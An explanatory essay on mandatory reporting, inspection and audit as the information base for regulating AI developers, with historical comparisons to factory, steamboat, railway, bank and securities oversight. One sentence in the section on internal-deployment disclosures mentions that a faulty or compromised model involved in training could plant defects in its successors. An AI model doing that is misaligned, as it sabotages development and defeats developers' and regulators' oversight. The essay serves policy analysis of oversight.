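# Mandatory reports and inspection powers as the information base for regulating AI developers

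## What a regulator of AI developers needs to know and how it can find out

Governments usually learn what regulated companies are doing through mandatory reports and inspections. Banks send their supervisors figures on their loans, factory owners let safety inspectors in, and companies under investigation hand over records when an official with legal authority demands them. Since 2023, governments have begun, unevenly, to use the same tools with AI developers, the companies that build the large models behind chatbots and coding agents.

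In the United States, the rules for AI developers vary by state, and federal safeguards remain mostly voluntary, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explains. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Congress has three serious bills before it but has passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a shared design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have the power to block dangerous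 models. That regulator would need to know which models to examine, and at present it would have little information to help it decide.

### What the developer knows and the state does not

A developer knows what data it used for training, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers often cannot see this information. Companies have fair reasons for some of the secrecy, since the details can help competitors and thieves, but whatever the motive, it leaves a regulator without the information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on advanced models, warns that a regulator without good information may aim at the wrong targets or choose remedies that do harm.

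The gap is widest for internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before release. When a company sells a model, officials can read customers' complaints, researchers' findings and journalists' reports without needing permission. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that there is no such public information about a model used only by staff. The internal version may also be riskier, because developers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start new training.

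*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that, in the extreme case, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. This scenario is hypothetical, and large data centres are hard to hide, but they look much the same from outside whatever their chips are doing.

A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law before demanding information from it. Kwon and Casper observe that this is circular for a model used only inside the company. To establish that the law applies, the regulator needs to know how large the model is, what it can do and how staff use it, but it cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. Registration solves part of the problem. New York has opened a portal where developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported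 in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state will then know who the large developers are, but it will not learn from the register what models they run.

### Compute, training runs and thresholds

Much of the debate about what to report concerns compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a set of chips.

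A reporting threshold is the amount of compute, hardware or revenue above which a duty to report applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its main threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A hypothetical chip that completes a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need just under four months.

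Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because it requires hardware that somebody has to buy, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how officials can roughly estimate what a developer can build, even from public information about compute. Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off between two kinds of rule. Officials can check a mechanical threshold, but it may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A rule about what a model does inside the company fits the risk better, but officials then depend on the company's own description.

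### The facts worth collecting

A fact belongs on the list if knowing it would change what an official does. Most of the left-hand column below comes from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which has one of the fuller lists. The right-hand column gives one of the decisions that each fact could change.

| What the regulator needs to know | A decision it informs |
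|---|---|
| Training runs, planned and finished | Whether to prepare tests now, before the model exists |
| Compute: chips the company owns or rents, and what it uses them for | Which companies the law covers and which sites to inspect |
| Results of safety tests | Whether government specialists should run further tests, for example on biological or hacking skills |
| Internal use: tasks, autonomy, human review | Whether to require safeguards before staff rely on a model |
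| Security of the model's parameters against theft | Whether to demand better protection before the next training run |
| Incidents and near misses | Whom to warn, and how fast |

Internal use is the hardest entry to turn into a question with a definite answer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt. It proposes asking what share of the compute that a company spends on running models internally goes to the models doing its most sensitive work, averaged over the past month. It also proposes asking whether those models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last question matters because a faulty or compromised model involved in training could plant defects in its successors.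 A growing internal share of compute is a sign that the company is automating its own research.

Such answers are commercially sensitive, and Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing them could push competitors to speed up. They propose publishing a summary and giving the details to the regulator. The idea has been raised in Washington, where the group Americans for Responsible Innovation put forward a disclosure framework in October 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

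### Five ways of finding out

A periodic report is a filing that a company must make at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An official can learn little from one quarter's chip count but can see a trend across eight, and can compare developers by asking them all the same question. However, a periodic report covers only what somebody thought to ask, and it goes out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be a different system, though no single change seemed large enough to mention.

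An incident report is a filing that a company must make within a set number of hours or days of a triggering event. It lets officials learn of the event while the information is still useful, which is why, after the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, the federal task force on AI is considering making such reports mandatory, as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). But officials don't learn from it how the company normally operates, and so how the failure came about. Incident reporting also depends on the company noticing the event.

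In an inspection, officials examine premises, records or systems themselves, through a visit or a technical examination. They can find what nobody reported, but they see only the conditions on that day, and a company that expects them can tidy up first. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of auditing in other fields, cites a study of nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care. Announced visits could be better suited to finding organisational problems, perhaps because the right people and papers are there.

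An information order, such as a subpoena, is a binding demand for documents, data or testimony. It can reveal more about a company's past, and about what its managers knew, than any other tool. But an official has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even the model's parameters. Kwon and Casper object that the department might never have a reason to send a demand to a company that uses its model only internally. Often an employee will have to provide that reason, so most proposals pair these tools with whistleblower protections.

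In an audit, an outside private body checks a company's statements or conduct. Auditors can bring skills that the state lacks and can stay longer than an inspector. But what they find depends on the access they get, and a regulator who relies on them is trusting a second private party. Audits are also the most readily available tool in Washington, because companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

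### Why the tools need one another

A hypothetical example shows how reports can help a regulator decide where to inspect. The law requires developers to report each quarter how many chips they hold and every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In April, a developer called Tarnfield reports 20,000 chips and no such run. In July, it reports 60,000 chips and still no such run. Its customer numbers have hardly changed. Nothing in the filing breaks a rule, but the regulator has a dozen developers to watch and few inspectors, and the unexplained growth in chips gives it a reason to send them to Tarnfield.

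The inspectors find half the new chips running a model the company has never announced. Engineers use it to write training code, most of which nobody reviews. Tarnfield trained the model in two runs, first with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and later with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Each run was below the threshold, but together they come to 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. After two days on site, the inspectors cannot tell whether someone split the training to avoid reporting it or read the form literally. The regulator therefore orders the company to produce its planning papers and test results since January. Whatever those papers show, the regulator uses the next quarterly form to require the total compute behind each model.

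The inspectors would have had no particular reason to go to Tarnfield without the filings. The July report was accurate in every line, and it would have gone unchallenged if they had not inspected the site. An incident report would have come only after something had gone wrong.

Reports also depend on inspections, because the prospect of a visit changes what a company writes down. Suppose that leaving out an awkward fact is worth $20 million to a developer and that the fine for doing so is $100 million. A company that cares only about money will leave the fact out whenever it puts the chance of discovery below one in five. If nobody ever inspects, that chance may be close to zero, and the size of the fine hardly matters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that neither the American order nor the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed a practical system of spot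 checks, or random inspections.

No direct evidence yet shows that inspection makes AI filings more honest. The nearest finding in *Outsider Oversight* comes from accounting, where auditors the US audit regulator could inspect produced better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

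### Two objections

Self-reports can mislead. Kolt and colleagues, who favour reporting, list deliberate misreporting and honest error among the obstacles, and *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. A duty to hand over test results also gives a developer a reason to test less thoroughly, and if it does, its reports will be truthful but contain little information.

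The usual answer is that the state has to start with the companies' accounts, because the companies have the expertise, and then check them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's law as empowering public bodies to verify what the industry claims. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in the same law in January 2026, and if they are right, California has so far relied more on companies' accounts than on checking them.

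The other objection is that officials may not understand what they see in an inspection or read in an accurate filing. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose systems that now dominate the field. The American centre that tests advanced models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In November 2026 the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. More reports would not obviously help an office in that condition. Officials need little expertise to read some of the facts in the table, such as a count of chips, but they need a great deal to judge a safety test.

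Both objections are much older than AI, and other regulators have had to work despite them. Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force, has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve as models, the Hindustan Times reported in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) had already placed both agencies near the top in a systematic search of US federal agencies. It scored them on features that seemed relevant to AI, including expertise, measured by the share of staff with doctorates, and fines against the largest companies. The SEC ranked at the top on fines but only at the 73rd percentile on expertise. These measures are crude, and the paper offers them as a guide to which cases to study rather than as a judgment of any agency. Still, the SEC's scores suggest that a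 regulator can act against powerful companies without the most highly qualified staff in government.

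## Factory inspectors, steamboat inspectors and railway accounts, 1833 to 1914

Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. Parliament had been passing laws on children's work in textile mills since 1802, but a government commission reported in 1833 that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative". The powers Parliament gave the inspectors were largely a response to the ways the earlier laws had failed.

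### Laws without inspectors

The 1802 Act covered apprentices and others in cotton and similar mills. It required local magistrates to appoint two visitors each year, neither connected with a mill, who could enter mills whenever they thought fit and report in writing. Magistrates often failed to appoint them. Parliament conceded in the *Factories Act 1833* that mill owners had evaded the law partly because no officer had the special duty of enforcing it.

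The mill owner Robert Owen wanted the 1819 law, which banned children under nine from cotton mills, to provide for paid, qualified inspectors. Parliament left inspection to the magistrates, as Hutchins and Harrison recount in *A History of Factory Legislation*. Some magistrates owned mills. A law of 1825 stopped mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing factory cases, and another in 1831 extended the ban to their brothers.

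Parliament also offered informers half the fine, which came to between £5 and £10, a large sum for a mill hand. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform, and a worker who informed could not get a job anywhere his name was known. Many had another reason to keep quiet. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of the under-eighteens. A spinner hired his own child assistants and produced more yarn if they stayed late.

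Lord Ashley, who led the parliamentary campaign for shorter hours, proposed a bill in 1833 that would in effect have required periodic reports. Each employer would have sent a county official a register of working hours every quarter, with a sworn statement that he had obeyed the law. A false entry would have cost him £50 to £100 and exposed him to trial for perjury. Hutchins and Harrison object that heavier penalties and larger rewards did nothing about the workers' reluctance to complain. The objection seems right, because if no worker would speak and no official could enter, it is hard to see who would have shown an entry to be false.

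The idea of government inspectors came partly from manufacturers. The commissioners noted, rather cynically, that its main supporters were owners who wanted their competitors' hours cut to match their own. These owners were self-interested, but they had a fair point about enforcement, because without inspection an owner who obeys the law loses business to one who doesn't.

### The powers of the four inspectors

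The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills. It limited those under thirteen to 48 hours' work a week, after a phasing-in period, and people under eighteen to twelve hours a day. An inspector could enter any mill the Act covered whenever it was running, day or night. He could question anyone he found there, on oath if he wished, and a witness who ignored his summons risked two months in prison.

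The inspector could also order an owner to keep a register of the children, their hours and their absences, which he could read and copy at any time. He could order the owner to send him any other information about the workers or their work that he thought he needed. One official could therefore inspect, require records and issue something very like an information order.

The inspectors could make binding rules and try offenders themselves, as magistrates did. Parliament removed both powers in the *Factories Act 1844*. Martin's *Leonard Horner*, a study of the best-known inspector, describes how Parliament wrote into the same Act the methods that the inspectors had worked out in practice. Horner, a former linen merchant and a serious geologist, was an inspector for almost 26 years, mostly in Lancashire, the centre of the textile trade.

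Each inspector had to keep minutes of his visits and report to a government minister at least twice a year on the state of the mills and whether their owners were obeying the law. The regular reports therefore came from officials who had been inside the mills. The four inspectors also had to meet twice a year to make their rules as uniform as they could. Hutchins and Harrison credit the reports with removing much of the ignorance that had led to defective laws. The reports were not wholly independent, though. The Home Office often required Horner to revise his, and in 1856 he refused to remove a passage accusing certain magistrates and manufacturers of deliberately flouting the intention of the law on dangerous machinery.

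The 1833 Act also had gaps. The government could appoint assistants to the inspectors, but they could enter only the schoolroom, the office and other parts of the mill where no manufacturing took place, so they could read the register but not count the children at work. An owner also paid only one penalty a day for any one kind of offence, normally between £1 and £20, so the fine for overworking fifty children could be the same as for overworking one.

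### Forged ages and false shifts

The scheme depended on knowing children's ages, which at first nobody could reliably establish. England did not register births until 1837. The historian Peter Kirby describes the age clauses as largely inoperable when the inspectors started work, because the gap between birth and baptism varied so much that parish registers were a poor guide to age. Some parents produced pages from family Bibles, often visibly altered.

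The inspectors fell back on the certificate the Act required, in which a surgeon or physician stated that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. A surgeon could at least examine a child's appearance, but it was less definite than age, and two honest surgeons could disagree about it. Inspectors also received certificates signed by dentists and cow-doctors, and some of the qualified men who signed depended on the mill owners for their living.

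The certificate was also easy to transfer. A family or employer would send an older, stronger child to the surgeon, then use the certificate to get a younger one into the mill. Hutchins and Harrison report that a single certificate could serve a hundred children, and that one Glasgow boy made a regular trade of presenting himself to one doctor after another. Forging a certificate could bring two months in prison, but the certificates used in these cases were often genuine ones issued for a different child.

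Robert Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, responded by accepting certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary at first refused to support him but later gave way, and the other inspectors adopted the system. Horner tried using height and the state of the teeth as physical measures that would depend less on a surgeon's opinion. He became attached to the physical test, and even after birth certificates were available he told his surgeons to go on judging by strength and appearance and to consult documents only in disputed cases. Martin thinks this was probably unlawful.

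Working hours were even harder to check. Under the "false relay system", employers moved children in and out on staggered shifts. An inspector who arrived at four in the afternoon could see a child at a machine but could not tell how long that child had been working. He had to rely on the owner's register and the word of people who depended on the owner for their wages.

Parliament eventually changed the rule so that inspectors could see a breach for themselves. From 1853, all the women, young people and children protected by the law in a given mill had to work within the same twelve hours, either 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. or 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. An inspector who found a child at work at 7:30 p.m. therefore had evidence of a breach without having to check a register.

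### What the prosecutions show

Horner at first assumed that most manufacturers would cooperate, but soon found that they would not. His report of January 1839, reproduced in *Inspectors of Factories*, describes widespread evasion by both owners and workers. Even so, he prosecuted as little as possible. Martin finds that Horner dealt with minor faults, such as missing notices and doubtful age certificates, by talking to the owner and getting a promise. He went to court mainly over working hours, and then only when persuasion had failed or an owner had broken his word.

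After 1844 the factory inspectors had to bring prosecutions before local magistrates, some of them manufacturers, who could easily acquit on a technicality, impose a trivial fine or ignore the intimidation of witnesses. The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* reproduces a page of cases from 1862. Mary Jones, who ran a mill near Bridgend in Wales, had employed three young people after six in the evening. She paid a £1 penalty and £1 in costs, and the inspectors dropped two of the three charges once she had paid their costs. The page also names the magistrates, so readers could see who had set the fine.

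There were also very few inspectors. By Martin's count, the four inspectors had eight sub-inspectors under them in 1833, 15 in 1845 and 20 in 1864. The number reached 55 in 1878, by which time Parliament had extended the law to the rest of manufacturing. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn studied the inspectors' enforcement policy between 1844 and 1864 and attributed much of the reluctance to prosecute to scarce resources. Inspectors could not visit factories on days they spent in court. Martin gives more weight to loopholes in the law and the need to stay on working terms with the owners, which is compatible with Bartrip and Fenn's explanation.

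Historians disagree about whether the prosecutions succeeded. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that they had. Bartrip (1985) replied in *Success or failure?*, and Peacock (1985), in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, asked whether the two sides agreed more than they thought. Historians have not agreed on whether magistrates applied the acts fairly. Conviction counts cannot settle the question, because they rise both when owners break the law more often and when the government hires more inspectors. The record was also lopsided, since the Home Secretary told Parliament in August 1895 that an annual report printed every conviction, but a member had to ask whether anyone kept a list of failed cases (Hansard).

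The inspectors also needed supervision. Martin calls James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, lax and possibly corrupt, and in 1859 Horner demanded the resignation of a corrupt sub-inspector without first asking his superiors. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, describes a civil service in which patrons still handed out posts and discipline was haphazard, and sees Horner as part of a change in what people expected of officials. If Cawood is right, the inspectorate succeeded partly because of the character of a few men, which a legislature cannot guarantee by law.

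### Steamboats: from a vague inspection to a boiler test

Boiler explosions on American steamboats were obvious without a register, but preventing them required an official to find the weakness beforehand. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded moments after it left the dock at Cincinnati, and about 150 of some 270 people on board were killed or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year.

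The 1838 Act required steamboat owners to obtain a certificate from an inspector. The local federal judge appointed the inspector, who had to understand steamboats but could have no financial interest in building them. Few people qualified, because most who knew the trade had money in it, and judges were no better than Congress at recognising expertise. Congress had also not defined a safe boiler. The law required "suitable" lifeboats but left each inspector to decide what that meant, so a boat that failed in one port might pass in another.

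At least seventy people died in the *Henry Clay* disaster of July 1852, which happened while the steamboat was racing a rival down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. The 1852 Act listed the materials that builders could use for boilers, set numbers for lifeboats, life preservers and fire extinguishers, and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. It also put nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President, over the local ones.

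Its most important technical change was the hydrostatic test. The inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps the pressure above its operating level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding as it would with steam. The test replaced an inspector's general impression with a result that a second inspector could repeat. Inspectors also had to check the safety valves and the fusible plugs, soft metal pieces that melt and release steam if the boiler overheats.

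*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that compares early safety laws with recent AI bills, credits the 1852 Act with making steamboats safer. That is likely, but the best-known death tolls do not prove it. The worst steamboat disaster came thirteen years after the Act, in April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. It had more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, and over 1,700 died. The boat had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far more people than it was built for.

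One wreck in wartime conditions is weak evidence about ordinary travel, as is the loss of the *Moselle* in 1838. A fair comparison would need the number of explosions per thousand trips, and even a fall in that rate could have other causes. Boiler-making was improving anyway. Railways were taking passengers from the rivers, and a line along the Hudson had opened in full the year before the *Henry Clay* was lost. Crews may also have grown more careful after so many disasters.

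The *Sultana* shows where the new system was weak. Local officials still carried out the inspections, and some tolerated defects that the law forbade. The rules also dealt mainly with the machine rather than how people used it. The Act barred engineers from tampering with the safety valve but did not expressly bar captains from racing. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to limit passenger numbers. *Boiler Wrecks* concludes that regulation succeeds only when it combines technical expertise, central oversight and an ability to adapt. That is a strong claim to base on a handful of cases, but the steamboat history does support the need for expertise and central oversight.

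### Railways: reports that could not be compared

Congress began its regulation of railways with paperwork. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways that crossed state lines to charge reasonable rates, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce this. The commission could not judge whether a rate was reasonable without some idea of what it cost to run the line.

Section 20 of the Act let the commission demand annual reports, which had to cover each railway's shares and debts, the value of its property, its wages, its spending on improvements, its earnings and its profit or loss. Section 12 let the commission inquire into how railways ran their business and call for witnesses and books on any matter it was investigating. If a witness refused, the commission had to ask a court to enforce its demand, and several railway men fought the commission in court.

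The railways filed their reports, but each took its figures from books it kept in its own way. Section 20 allowed the commission to prescribe uniform accounts if it found this practicable. The commission issued a standard classification of expenses, but it had no standing right to send someone to check whether a company's ledgers followed the classification.

Two railways could account for the same expense differently. Suppose two hypothetical railways, the Alder Valley and the Prairie Northern, each take in $10 million in a year, spend $7 million running trains, and spend another $1 million replacing worn-out timber bridges with steel ones. The Alder Valley's accountant treats the bridges as repairs and counts the full $1 million as an expense that year. The Prairie Northern's accountant treats them as new property that the company will own for decades, and counts none of it as an expense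 that year.

| | Alder Valley | Prairie Northern |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Cost of running trains | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Bridge spending charged to the year | $1.0 million | nothing |
| Reported profit | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |

The Prairie Northern reports 50 percent more profit than the Alder Valley, though the two businesses differ only in their accounting methods. A farmer who ships grain on the Prairie Northern could use its report to complain that he is paying too much, while the Alder Valley could use its own to ask for higher rates. Neither accountant has lied, and each can defend his method, but if the commission added up a hundred such reports, the total would mean very little.

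A common accounting rule removes the difference. Suppose the commission requires a railway to record as an expense for that year what it would have cost to rebuild the bridges in timber, and allows it to count only the extra cost of steel as new property. If timber would have cost $600,000, both companies report a profit of $2.4 million.

But the rule depends on a number that only the railway knows. If the Prairie Northern reports $200,000 for the timber instead of $600,000, its profit rises to $2.8 million. That profit figure is false, even though the form is complete and uses the official definition. Somebody has to read the engineers' estimates and the invoices to find this out.

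The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set maximum railway rates, which increased its need for reliable figures. The Act also let the commission prescribe the form of every account and record that a railway kept, and made it illegal to keep any others, even if they were accurate. The commission gained access to all the accounts at all times, and could send its own examiners to inspect them without waiting for a complaint.

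A railway that did not keep the prescribed accounts, or refused to open them for inspection, owed $500 for each day of the violation. Anyone who knowingly made a false entry could go to prison for up to three years. To protect the companies, Congress provided that an examiner could also go to prison for disclosing, without permission, what he had read. The commission's new system of accounts took effect in July 1907.

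Uniform accounts let the commission compare one company with another and one year with the next, and catch a company that departed from the rule. The figures still depended on which rule was chosen, and a different rule about bridges would give both railways a different profit.

The mill inspectors could enter any mill and read any register, but they struggled to enforce an age limit while nobody could establish a child's age. Ashley's quarterly register would have defined working hours clearly enough, but there would have been nobody to check it. A useful filing needs a definition that every company applies in the same way and an official who is entitled to see the record behind the number. A form on compute needs both. Two developers could train identical models and report different totals because one had counted its failed attempts and the other hadn't, and a regulator could discover this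 only by looking at the logs.

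## Bank examinations and company filings since 1863

American banks had a standard reporting form and an inspector decades before American railways did. In 1863, partly to help pay for the Civil War, Congress created a system of national banks and put it under a new Treasury official, the Comptroller of the Currency. The banking laws of 1863 and 1864 required each national bank to report its finances every quarter and let the Comptroller send examiners to inspect all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Companies that sold shares to the public had no comparable federal duty until the 1930s, when Congress chose to rely far more on the companies' own filings and on private accountants than on official visits.

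### From a quarterly form to an order to fix the problem

National banks at first reported on dates they knew in advance, which gave them time to make their books look better for the day. From 1869 the Comptroller called for figures at least five times a year, each time as of a day that had already passed. Bankers still use the name "call report", though they now know the dates in advance. Every insured US bank reports its position at the end of each quarter, normally within 30 days, on standard schedules covering its loans, overdue debts, investments, deposits, capital and income.

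Every bank reports under the same definitions, so supervisors can compare banks without visiting them. Suppose a bank has $2.5 billion in assets and $200 million in capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are in danger. Its capital is 8 percent of its assets, which looks comfortable, and it reports hardly any overdue loans. But its lending has grown by 30 percent in a year, compared with 5 percent at similar banks. A statistical screen flags this growth, and the supervisors plan a closer look at the new loans.

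The examiners would have visited anyway, because state banks get an examination every 12 or 18 months, depending on their size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* The screen mostly affects where the examiners look and how many of them go. At this bank they read the loan files and find $100 million lent to a property developer who has kept up his payments only because the bank keeps lending him the money to pay interest. If the bank is going to lose 60 percent of that $100 million, its capital falls to $140 million, or 5.7 percent of its remaining assets. The call report alone would have shown a fast-growing bank with almost no bad loans.

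The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) and sensitivity to market movements such as a rise in interest rates. The system is called CAMELS, after the initials. Examiners use judgment to set the overall rating rather than averaging the six scores, so a badly managed bank can get a poor rating while its profits are still good.

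Supervisors keep the ratings confidential. Publishing a poor rating could start a run on the bank, and managers may speak more freely if their answers stay private. But this secrecy usually prevents outsiders from judging the supervisors until a bank has failed.

Along with the rating, the bank receives a list of problems it must correct. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many state banks and the parent companies of most others, calls these "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if urgent. If the bank does not fix the problems, supervisors can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement on what the bank will do. They can also issue a formal order, which is normally public, and can fine the bank or remove its managers.

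### Examiners who stay

Supervisors examine the largest banks more or less continuously. The Comptroller's office has long stationed resident examiners inside the biggest national banks. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank, which for American firms means one with at least $100 billion in assets. The team meets managers weekly, monthly or quarterly and reads the bank's internal risk reports. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which supervisors put the same questions to several banks at once and compare the answers.

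A permanent team of examiners can see a problem develop between quarterly filings, and it learns whom to ask. It may also come to see things as the bank does. Congress bars a bank's senior examiners from taking a job there for a year after they leave government, to reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible employer. The agencies also move lead examiners to other banks after several years.

### What public companies have to file

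The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, passed after the stock market crash of 1929, created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The act let the SEC require annual and quarterly reports from companies whose shares traded on an exchange, and require independent accountants to certify the annual reports. The annual report, Form 10-K, describes the company's business and risks and contains its audited accounts. The SEC added a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, in 1970. Accountants review the quarterly figures but do not fully audit them.

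Deciding what belongs in such a report has never been easy. The standard answer is that an investor needs to know whatever is material to a decision to buy, sell or hold a share. A. A. Sommer, an SEC commissioner, cited this in a 1973 speech, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, as an example of an answer given with "frustrating generality". The SEC's forms turn the principle into specific items, much as the call report does for a bank's condition.

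SEC staff read the filings and write to companies about doubtful passages, but they do not routinely visit a manufacturer or a software company to compare its figures with its books. They do examine stockbrokers and investment advisers. If they suspect any company of fraud, they can subpoena records and witnesses, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. For most companies, a private accountant paid by the company does the checking that a government examiner does at a bank.

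Audited accounts can still be badly wrong, as those of the energy company Enron were. In November 2001 Enron cut the profits it had reported for earlier years by nearly $600 million, largely because it had kept losses and debts in partnerships outside its main accounts. It went bankrupt the following month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and then destroyed documents about them.

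Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the offence is wilful. This makes it harder for a chief executive to blame a false number on a subordinate.

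Internal controls are procedures that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also record it. Managers must assess these controls each year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on whether they work. An outsider can check the controls before anything goes wrong, whereas a false figure may not be discovered until years later.

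The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Every year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then, which gives the firm a reason to fix them quickly.

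### Did compulsory disclosure help investors?

Economists have argued about this since 1964, when George Stigler published what ProMarket calls the first serious critique of the SEC's disclosure system. George Benston made the best-known case against the 1934 Act in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973). He compared large companies that had published their sales before the Act with companies that had not. If the new information was valuable, the Act should have affected the second group's share prices more, but he found no measurable effect.

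The comparison could easily have missed benefits of the Act. The New York Stock Exchange already required listed companies to disclose a good deal, and even companies that had kept their sales private published other figures. The Act also introduced new enforcement for both groups, so comparing them could not measure the value of that enforcement.

A 1964 law allowed a cleaner test by extending the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers and not on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares these companies with similar ones on the exchanges, which already had to comply. Shares of the most affected companies rose about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the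 law's proposal and the date it took effect, the difference was 11.5 to 22.1 percent.

The figure for the longer period is less reliable, because more can happen to a company's shares in a year than in a few weeks. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of insiders who had been profiting from what other shareholders did not know. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that compulsory disclosure was worthless to investors. In *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, Binz and Graham studied the 1934 Act itself, looking only at the short period around each earnings announcement. They found that the announcements became more informative after the Act, especially for the companies it affected most.

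These studies measure the value of disclosure to shareholders, who can sell their shares when they read something alarming. Most of what a regulator would want from an AI developer is too sensitive to publish, so the regulator itself would have to act on it. Evidence from banking is closer to that situation.

### When the supervisors left

In September 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations took deposits and mostly made home loans. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the official reason for the move was better transport. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and nearly all of those who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Two field supervisors split the district, which had almost 500 lenders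 across 550,000 square miles.

The rules had not changed, so the move came close to an experiment in removing supervision alone. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), a draft of a paper published in 2021, compares federally chartered lenders in the five states with those elsewhere. It takes the change in the five states after the move and subtracts the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of anything that happened to the whole industry.

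The lenders that had lost their supervisors moved into riskier property loans. On average, the share of their assets in such loans rose about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at lenders elsewhere, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Their total assets grew 15 to 21 percent faster. The increase in risky lending stopped in early 1986, when the other regions sent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many lenders received their first full examination in two or three years, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, largely because of what the visitors found.

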